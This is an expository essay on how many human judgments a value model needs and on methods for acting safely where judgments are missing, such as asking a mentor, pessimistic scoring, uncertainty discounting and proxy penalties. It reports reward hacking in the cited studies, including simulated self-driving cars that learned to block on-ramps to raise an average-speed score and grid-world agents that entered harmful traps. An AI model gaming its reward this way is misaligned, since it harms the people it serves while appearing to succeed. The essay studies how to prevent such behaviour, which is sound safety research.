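A high eluder dimension doesn't always mean that a project needs many queries. On a scale with n levels of monitoring, functions with a single limit have an eluder dimension of n, because an opponent could present the levels in increasing order, and each new one could be the first that the rater rejects. But a project that chooses its own questions can start in the middle. Li and colleagues compare the eluder dimension with the star number, which reflects how many labels a learner needs when it can choose any question from a pool. The star number is the largest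 number of cases such that, for each one, some function differs from the expected answers on that case alone. For functions with a single limit, it is only 2, because only the answers for the two levels next to the limit can change without changing any others.

### One artificial neuron

Value models are usually neural networks, which allow far more possibilities than a weighted sum. The basic unit of many networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. Li and colleagues prove that the set of functions such a unit can compute has an eluder dimension of at least

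(R / 4ε)^(d/2)

where d is the number of inputs, R limits the size of the weights and the constant, and ε is the tolerance. The inputs are measured on continuous scales. With ε equal to a fortieth of R, this is at least 100,000 for ten inputs and 10 billion for twenty.

This is because a unit can output zero everywhere except in one small region. The number of such regions that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An answer of zero in one region gives no information about the others, so this is again the problem of one exceptional future. The star number is at least as large as the value given by the same formula, so choosing the order of the questions does not remove the difficulty.

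Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that finding the highest output of an unknown network with one hidden layer can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if the answers contain no errors. They also show that optimistic search can waste queries when the true function is as simple as a weighted sum. If the project considers even slightly nonlinear functions, the search may keep checking for peaks that some network could have but the true function does not.

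They therefore study the more modest goal of finding a local maximum, an option that no small change would improve. Their algorithm alternates between improving the option according to the current model and updating the model. The number of samples it needs depends on how complex the set of functions is, not on how many features describe an option. If the true function has a single peak, as when every feature brings diminishing returns, the local maximum is also the best option overall.

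For whole futures, this would mean starting from a future people understand and improving it gradually. The final future could be much worse than a distant one that the search never reached. These are also worst-case results. Networks trained on human judgments may not have peaks confined to tiny regions, but a project can't count on that without evidence.

### Ten thousand futures without a disaster

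A project that can't guarantee low error everywhere can at least estimate how often something goes wrong. Suppose raters judge 10,000 random futures from a system and find no bad ones. The system could still produce bad futures about 0.03% of the time. Under the rule of three, the highest rate we can't exclude with 95% confidence after n clean results is roughly 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. If the system drew uniformly from the thirty-question world, a 0.03% rate would mean that about 322,000 of that world's futures were bad. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean answers.

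The limit applies to an optimizer only if the futures it chooses resemble the sampled ones. Keeping the best of eight futures raises the limit to 0.24%, and after reinforcement learning the same 10,000 answers would support only a very weak limit.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose drawing a sample of requirements as well as a sample of cases. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how much data a learner needs for low average error. Each requirement has a way to measure errors, a source of examples, and a threshold for acceptable error. For example, a value model's average error might have to stay below 5 points in futures with universal monitoring, no vote and no emigration. Because each requirement has its own source of examples, a rare kind of future can receive as much attention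 as a common one. Better predictions about ordinary futures can't make up for failing a requirement about rare ones.

Suppose a project wants 95% confidence that at most 1% of all requirements are badly violated, meaning that the error exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method draws 600 new requirements and tests the model on 35 new examples of each, or 21,000 examples in total. If the model passes every test, it receives the certificate. The rule of three would need only 300 requirements, but the method doubles that number because 35 examples can miss a bad violation nearly half the time.

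Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on those used in training takes more data than certifying a clean result. A project needs a number of new requirements proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error it can accept in the estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can do better in general, apart from a constant factor. The project must also choose the model before it draws the requirements. If it retrains the model after a failure, it needs a new sample for the next test.

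The certificate covers only the source the requirements came from. If no one includes a requirement about emigration, no number of tests will make up for the omission, and a thousand near-copies of one requirement may cover little more than the original. The certificate also applies only to a finished model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a model must see in training before it is likely to satisfy new ones, except in restricted cases, such as a finite list of candidate models whose errors can be measured exactly.

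### Reaching agreement and passing on values

Other theorists ask how much a person and an AI system must communicate. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers two perfectly rational agents, Alice and a robot called Rob, who want to agree on the expected value of some quantity. They start with different probabilities for the D possible states of a task and take turns sending messages, for example their current estimates. To bring their estimates within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need a number of messages that grows no faster than

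D + 1/(ε² δ²)

If the agents start with the same probabilities, a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reduces the bound to 1/(δ ε²), however large D is. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. If the agents start with different probabilities and D is the number of futures in the thirty-question world, the bound is over a billion.

The comparison shows how valuable shared assumptions can be, but neither number is an estimate of how many ratings to collect. Both numbers are upper bounds on the messages needed, so fewer might be enough. A message can also contain a precise estimate, which is far more informative than a rater's yes or no. And Alice and Rob may agree on a wrong estimate. Nayebi also presents a lower bound and concludes that coordination becomes impractical when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large.

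Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that adding more labels can't overcome the limits of human judgment. The paper treats feedback as a channel with two stages, in which people first compress what they want into a judgment and then express that judgment as an answer. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, any wrong guess is a complete failure, and an answer carries at most C bits of information about the target. The failure rate is then at least

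1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and 3 bits per answer, the learner fails at least 60% of the time, regardless of how many examples it has seen from other cases.

This lower limit assumes that the learner gets only one answer about each target, as might happen with a chatbot whose many users each want something different and say very little about it. A project that asks repeatedly about the same values can do better, because information from separate answers adds up. Ten error-free yes/no answers can identify one value function among 1,024. Repetition would fail only if every answer left out the same information, for example because raters never notice a difference they would care about if they understood it.

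### Answers that are wrong in the same direction

Random errors average out over many answers, but systematic ones don't. Suppose 70% of raters approve of a future because its description leaves out the drug in the water, although 70% would reject it if they knew. With 100 answers, the estimated approval rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, but the estimate stays near 70% approval. Careful interviews with 21 people who learn about the drug before judging would produce a majority for rejection about 97% of the time.

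Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to count the queries needed when feedback is unreliable in part of the space. Situations arrive at random, and the learner decides whether to ask about each one. A share α of them are hard. The paper compares two possible worlds that differ only in the hard situations, where the feedback differs from a coin toss by ε. If γ is the value at stake in those situations, then after n random situations the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

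(γ / 4) × exp(−n α κ)

where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small. The exponential works in the learner's favour, because this lower limit on the loss shrinks rapidly as n grows. The bound therefore implies a need for roughly 1/(αε²) situations, apart from a logarithmic factor, and not an exponential number. If 1% of situations are hard and the feedback there favours the better action 55% of the time, reducing the loss to 1% of γ takes at least about 16,000 situations.

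A project needs far fewer answers if something identifies the hard situations. Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags them, so that the learner asks only about those situations and goes with the majority answer. In the same example, about 920 answers would be enough, although finding that many hard situations would take some 92,000 random draws. A project that can generate hard situations directly, as ReQueST tries to do, would avoid most of those draws.

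However, these counts hold only if raters favour the better action more than half the time in both worlds, and the paper's definition doesn't guarantee that. For example, action A might be better in one world, where raters favour it 55% of the time, and action B better in the other, where raters favour it only 45% of the time. Either way, 55% of the answers are for A, so no number of answers can distinguish the two worlds. The oracle doesn't help, because it shows where the feedback is unreliable but not whether raters there favour the better or the worse action. The paper's simulated example also reverses which of two actions is better, so the same problem arises there.

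A project with this kind of bias needs a different source of evidence, because more queries of the same kind won't help. It could let raters investigate a future for longer, or compare quick judgments with the judgments of people who have lived under similar conditions. Both methods may have their own biases, but they are less likely to leave the same facts hidden.

### Do human values have enough structure?

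All the encouraging numbers depend on people's values having a structure a model can learn, such as a moderate number of important features that interact in small groups. The main evidence is that people can judge situations they have never encountered. They learned to do so from limited experience, with a brain of limited size, so they can't have stored a separate judgment for each possible future.

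A value model may also not have to start from nothing, because language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about what people love and fear. Raters' answers may only need to show which of the available concepts matter. Wang and colleagues' small value model was highly accurate on new comparisons, which is consistent with this. Interactions may also involve only a limited number of factors, as in the software systems where testing every combination of six settings would have found all the faults.

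Learning about a catastrophe also takes fewer questions if each step towards it makes a future noticeably worse, because raters' answers will then show the danger long before anyone judges the full combination. For example, people who would call it a catastrophe to be monitored with no vote and no way to leave probably dislike losing the vote even when they can still leave. With gradual worsening like this, a catastrophe that depends on ten answers might take dozens of questions to learn about, rather than a thousand.

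The limited size of the brain doesn't guarantee that a few thousand answers are enough, because a short description can still take many questions to find. A combination of thirty yes-or-no answers takes only 30 bits to write down, but finding it by trial and error takes over 500 million questions on average. People also have inborn reactions and bodily experience that a model lacks, so they may generalize correctly from examples that would leave the model with many possibilities.

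A model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons is weak evidence of its accuracy on rare exceptions. Some dangers, such as an accident with a pathogen, may give no warning. And if people partly construct their preferences while answering, there may be no fixed preference function for the queries to reveal. More answers would then describe how people respond to a certain kind of question, which may differ from what they would want after living in the future they were asked about.

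A project can treat simple value functions as more likely without excluding complicated ones. Russo and Van Roy show that, in their setting, this limits the damage from a wrong guess. If the assumed probabilities understate no possibility by more than a factor of 1,000, the algorithm's expected loss is at most 1,000 times what it would be if those probabilities were correct. This guarantee is weak, and it does not hold if the project gives the true value function a probability of zero.

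Some of this disagreement can be tested. A project could fit a value model with single features, then add pairs and triples of features, and see when its predictions for new futures stop improving. That would measure only the common interactions. To learn about rare ones, the project could run a strong adversarial search and record how many queries it takes to find each new kind of future that the model overrates. If that number grew quickly, the remaining exceptions would probably be few or well hidden. If the search still found unrelated failures at a steady rate after 100,000 queries, the project would have good reason to doubt that any practical number of queries would be enough.

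## Acting where no one has been asked

Even if no practical number of queries can cover every future, a system might be safe if it recognizes the futures nobody has judged. It could then ask a person before acting, or instead choose something people have already judged.

Two futures from earlier examples show how well this works. All four value models confidently overrate future C, which has universal monitoring, no vote and no emigration, and which 95% of raters would reject. Raters would love to live in the society without paid work, where everyone is comfortable, but the value models disagree about it because the only similar futures raters have judged were poor ones. A good method would keep the system from choosing future C but still let it choose the society without paid work.

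### Answering or admitting ignorance

In 2008, the computer scientists Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning. A program receives cases one at a time. For each, it must either give an answer or output "I don't know", and then it receives the correct answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate to within a set margin, and there must be a limit on how often it outputs "I don't know".

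One such program keeps a list of possible value functions and answers only if all the functions that fit the data agree. Otherwise, it asks a rater. If the list contains the true function and raters make no mistakes, each rater's answer eliminates at least one function, so a program that starts with 1,000 functions asks at most 999 questions. If value is a weighted sum of thirty features plus a constant, there are infinitely many possible functions, but 31 questions are still enough.

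In the trolley example, the program would ask only when it reached a scene on which the consequentialist and deontological functions disagree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, included this task in a 2016 research agenda as "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim is for a system to notice cases that its training data leave open and tell people about them.

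A program that must never be wrong may have to ask a huge number of questions. In the earlier example, where at most one of n futures is exceptional, it has to ask about each new future until it finds the exception, which could take n questions.

The method also fails on future C if every function on the list is additive. Once only one function remains, the program stops asking raters and gives C a high score. The method does better with the society without paid work, because the program asks raters as long as the functions on its list disagree, and the raters can approve of that society.

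### A mentor who can prevent a catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let a system make mistakes but try to keep it from doing irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe. In their model, the system faces a series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. To apply this to whole futures, we can treat each situation as a proposed plan, which the system can carry out or drop.

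Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The system never observes these probabilities, because in practice people only see whether a catastrophe has happened. Multiplying the probabilities for all T steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The system's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which is for the average loss per step to approach zero. Suppose the risk per step is 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. That risk approaches zero as T grows, but over 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99^10,000, or practically zero.

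The system needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If L is 1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the risk by at most 1 percentage point.

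Even with this assumption, it isn't generally safe for a system to stop asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks in an ever smaller share of situations, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that in some environments the algorithm almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided, though other environments may be much safer.

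The proof divides a line from 0 to 1 into sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. A question about one section so reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Suppose L is 1, and the system meets a million random situations spread over 10,000 sections but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and half of its guesses are wrong. A wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times, but the system takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

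The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. It is enough that the behaviour belongs to a known set of policies with a finite VC dimension and that situations are not too concentrated in one small region. It is also enough that the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that allows an opponent to choose the situations.

The following algorithm works under either condition. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that predicted the answer wrongly. Before it takes the action a policy recommends, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps the risk from each mistake small.

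Both the regret and the share of situations in which the algorithm asks then approach zero. With n features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
share of situations with a question: T^(−1/(4n+2))

With a single feature and a million situations, the two figures are 1% and 10%. With thirty features measured on a scale, the second figure is still 89% after a million situations, and reducing it to 10% would take 10^122 situations. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may need to ask less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

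### When a situation counts as familiar

In the 2024 model, the mentor and the system face the same situations whatever the system does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where each action affects what happens next and the system also has to earn rewards. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why the system needs help. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the system cannot tell which is which without trying one.

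Some earlier definitions of regret would count a system that entered Hell as successful, because nothing it did afterwards could make a difference. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so entering Hell counts as losing nearly everything the system could have gained.

In the new method, a default algorithm proposes an action, and the system takes it only if its current state is familiar, meaning within a set distance of a state where the mentor took the same action. A plan that resembles many rejected plans therefore still counts as unfamiliar if the system proposes to carry it out. The set distance shrinks as the number of steps, T, grows. The average loss per step and the share of steps on which the system asks a question then both fall roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number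 of features. With thirty features, reducing either to 10% would take about 10^62 steps.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are poor when there are many features, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure distances perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an unsolved problem.

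The distance also has to reflect what matters. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a system that compared only their widths would wrongly treat the two as similar. A better description of the spots would place them far apart.

Future C raises the same problem. Suppose the mentor has approved a future that differs from C on only one answer: it also has universal monitoring and no vote, but its citizens can emigrate. If the system counts futures that differ on one answer as familiar, it can choose C without asking. If it doesn't, every new combination of answers is unfamiliar, and there are over a billion combinations. The theorem still holds but guarantees little, because if closing the borders raises the risk of catastrophe by 95 percentage points, L must be at least 0.95, and a single mistake about a "familiar"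 future can be nearly as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that local generalization, or something like it, is necessary. Without it, a single mistake could make catastrophe certain, and a learnable mentor policy would not be enough.

### Sending uncertain cases to an AI judge

A system can ask another AI system some of its questions. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a small value model with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons before it answers. The small model compares two chatbot answers and estimates its own uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead. The estimate leaves out uncertainty from near ties, because a better judge could not settle those.

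The team tested this on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to detect value models that reward style over substance. The table shows accuracy when the judge gets the most uncertain pairs and when it gets the same number of random pairs.

| Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
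| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The savings were larger on RewardBench, an easier test. Sending the judge the 274 most uncertain pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, while sending it 1,270 random pairs took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

The uncertainty estimate also missed some mistakes on RM-Bench. After the judge had seen the most uncertain 44% of pairs, letting it see the rest would have raised accuracy by another 6.2 percentage points, all from pairs about which the small model was relatively confident. Future C could easily be such a case, because a combination of familiar features may lie close to the training data.

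Xu and colleagues also used the combination to train a chatbot. When 18% of comparisons went to the judge, the chatbot won 29.8% of its contests on the Arena-Hard test. It won 28.5% when the judge received about as many comparisons chosen at random, and 28.1% with no judge. They suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people as well, which would also provide new training data. For whole futures, asking people would be safer than relying on an AI judge, because a flattering description might mislead the judge as easily as it misleads the small model.

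### Choosing by the worst plausible score

A system that can't ask, or can't wait for an answer, can rank futures by a pessimistic score:

pessimistic score = estimated value − k × uncertainty

Suppose a familiar future has an estimated value of 4 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the society without paid work has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 4. With k = 2, their pessimistic scores are 3 and 2, so the system chooses the familiar future.

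If the estimate of each future's value is off by at most k times its uncertainty, the chosen future is worth at least its pessimistic score. It is also worse than the best future by at most 2k times the uncertainty about that best future. Raters' answers therefore only need to pin down the value of one excellent future. Uncertainty about bad futures does no harm, because it only lowers their scores.

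However, a cautious system passes up good futures that it doesn't know enough about. If the society without paid work really is worth 10 and the familiar future is worth 4, choosing the familiar one gives a result 6 points worse. An optimistic score can help the project decide what to ask about next. The society without paid work could plausibly be worth as much as 10 + 2 × 4 = 18, so it is a good future to ask people about, even though the system shouldn't choose it yet.

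Pessimism doesn't lower future C's score, because the value models agree on it. The guarantee doesn't apply, because C's true value is far outside the range that the models predict.

### Dividing by the uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes dividing the estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

discounted score = estimated value / (1 + λ × (α × σₘ + β × σₕ))

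Here σₘ measures disagreement between several value estimates, σₕ measures disagreement between human raters, and λ, α and β determine how much each matters. Singha argues that subtracting a penalty can eliminate the reward signal and make training unstable, whereas division reduces the signal gradually.

When α and β are both 0.5 and the raters all agree, the society without paid work scores slightly higher than the familiar future at λ = 1, by 3.3 to 3.2. At λ = 2, the familiar future scores higher, by 2.7 to 2.0.

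This formula is risky for value models trained on comparisons, because its results depend on where zero lies on the scale. Adding 100 to every estimate doesn't change any predicted comparison, but with λ = 1 it changes the discounted scores to 83 and 37, so the familiar future scores far higher. Negative values cause a worse problem. Suppose one future is known to have a value of −20, and another has an estimated value of −50 with an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 2, their discounted scores are −20 and −10, so the system chooses the future that is probably worse. Singha's proofs that the discount behaves sensibly assume positive values. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty instead avoids both problems.

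The main experiments used simple grid worlds with traps that gave the agent a tempting reward but were harmful. On a ten-by-ten grid, standard agents entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes of training, and Singha's agents entered them 274 times. The paper also reports counts of 141 and 10 for the last 100 episodes on a grid of the same size. The absolute numbers are hard to trust, but both sets of counts show a reduction of about 93%.

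Agents entered the trap much less often when they discounted rewards for uncertainty than when they only measured it. On a smaller grid, standard agents entered the trap about 16 times, and agents that measured both kinds of uncertainty without discounting rewards entered it 13.5 times. Discounting for disagreement between value estimates reduced this to 4, and discounting for both kinds of disagreement reduced it to nearly zero.

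The raters in these experiments were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give widely varying ratings to traps. That variation was a warning sign that future C lacks. The method assumes that when the estimated reward has a large error, it also has a large uncertainty. This assumption fails when every model overestimates the reward of the same future with low uncertainty.

Discounting for disagreement among raters is also a moral choice. It penalizes a future that half of the raters would love and half would hate, even if every rater is sure of their answer. A project might want that, but it should make that choice openly instead of treating the disagreement as measurement error.

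### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Future C might be detectable because it is rare, even if no model's estimate of its score is uncertain. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies systems that optimize an imperfect score while staying close to a base policy, such as the way people usually behave.

In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers. The goal is to reduce everyone's total travel time, but the cars are scored on the average speed of traffic. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. When the researchers optimized the score, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

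Laidlaw and colleagues call a score a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with true value under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true result worse than the base policy's. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the new behaviour differs from the base policy. It equals the sum of π²/μ from the section on coverage, minus 1, where μ is now the base policy instead of the training data. If the right-hand side is positive, the true result must have improved.

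Suppose r is 0.9, and the new policy raises the frequency of a common kind of future from 20% to 40%. Then χ² is 0.25 and the penalty is about 0.22. If the score rises by 0.4 standard deviations, the true value must rise by at least 0.2.

Now suppose the base policy leads to future C once in a thousand times, and the new policy does so half the time. This makes χ² about 249 and the penalty about 6.9. If C scores 3 standard deviations above average, the score gain is only about 1.5, so a system that maximizes the score minus the penalty would stay with the base policy, even though all the value models are confident about C.

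But if the society without paid work is just as rare and has the same score, it receives the same penalty, so we can't use rarity alone to tell an overrated future from an excellent one.

The protection against C also depends on knowing r, which people can estimate only by judging samples of the base policy's behaviour. Suppose the score is exactly right about everything except C, to which it gives 3 when the true value is −100. If ordinary futures have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true correlation is about 0.2. A sample of 700 futures would miss C about half the time, and the estimated correlation would then be 1. Since the penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²), it would then be zero.

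The table shows the true rewards in three simulated tasks. Higher numbers are better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy optimized freely | Best result with a penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and glucose tasks, the best penalized policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic task, where the system chose how tightly to restrict public life, it achieved only about 21%. Both figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best type and strength of penalty, and the true reward would be unknown in a real project.

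### Small changes that add up

How a penalty measures closeness also matters. The usual KL penalty compares the actions the new policy and the base policy would choose. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the two policies reach each situation. Penalties based only on actions did not improve on the base policy in the glucose or pandemic task. A society could drift in the same way if its government restricted freedom a little every year.

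Their χ² penalty also restricts rare outcomes much more than KL divergence does. In the earlier example of an output that became 10,000 times as common, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100. In a test on chatbot answers, where a larger reward model supplied the true score, the base policy scored 16.37 and unrestricted optimization reduced this to 9.16. Optimization scored 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty.

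### Searching less hard

A system can also limit how strongly it favours high scores. A softened version of best-of-n sampling picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). As τ increases, the method goes from behaving like ordinary best-of-n to choosing almost evenly.

Suppose seven of eight candidates score 1 and the eighth scores 3. Ordinary best-of-n always picks the eighth, while the softened version with τ = 1 picks it 51% of the time. If the eighth candidate is future C, softening reduces the average harm, but a 51% chance of catastrophe is still unsafe. If the eighth candidate is the society without paid work, the softened version misses it almost half the time.

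Softening is more useful when errors are moderate and common, as in ordinary chatbot answers. Yu and colleagues found that choosing the best of 512 answers was less accurate than choosing from fewer, so a weaker preference for the top score might have helped. The benefit still depends on how spread out the candidates' scores are. If the eighth candidate scored 10 instead of 3, the softened version would pick it 99.9% of the time.

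A quantilizer, which Laidlaw and colleagues list among the alternatives to their method, limits the chance of a rare disaster, however high the disaster scores. It chooses at random from the top-scoring share q of what the base policy would do, so any outcome is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy. If the base policy produces a disaster once in a million decisions and q is 1%, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could still reach 63%. The same limit applies to excellent outcomes that the base policy rarely produces.

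### Waiting for the mentor

Of these methods, only asking could let a system choose the society without paid work for good reasons, but someone has to answer in time. The guarantees by Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor responds before the system acts. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and finds 1% of them unfamiliar. Answering its questions would take about 14 hours of work a day at five seconds per answer, or about 208 people working eight-hour days at ten minutes per answer.

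If waiting is harmless, the system could do something familiar while it waits. But in an epidemic, carrying on as usual may be the most dangerous option. The project therefore has to decide in advance what the system should do when nobody answers, and different situations may need different defaults.

The mentor also has to understand the plan. The 2024 paper mentions a doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. Both know their work from experience, but nobody has lived through a century of universal monitoring. The theorems guarantee only that the system will do nearly as well as its mentor. If each of the mentor's choices carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding one over 1,000 decisions, and a system with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues say that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better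 not to use AI for that task at all.

Their model also gives the mentor a fixed policy, but people's standards can shift with each answer. Suppose a government proposes monitoring public squares, then streets, then private messages, then closing the borders to people who refuse monitoring. A mentor who compares each proposal only with the previous one might approve them all, and each approval makes the next one more familiar to the system. The mentor would be more likely to object in time if every question also showed where the sequence started and where it could lead.
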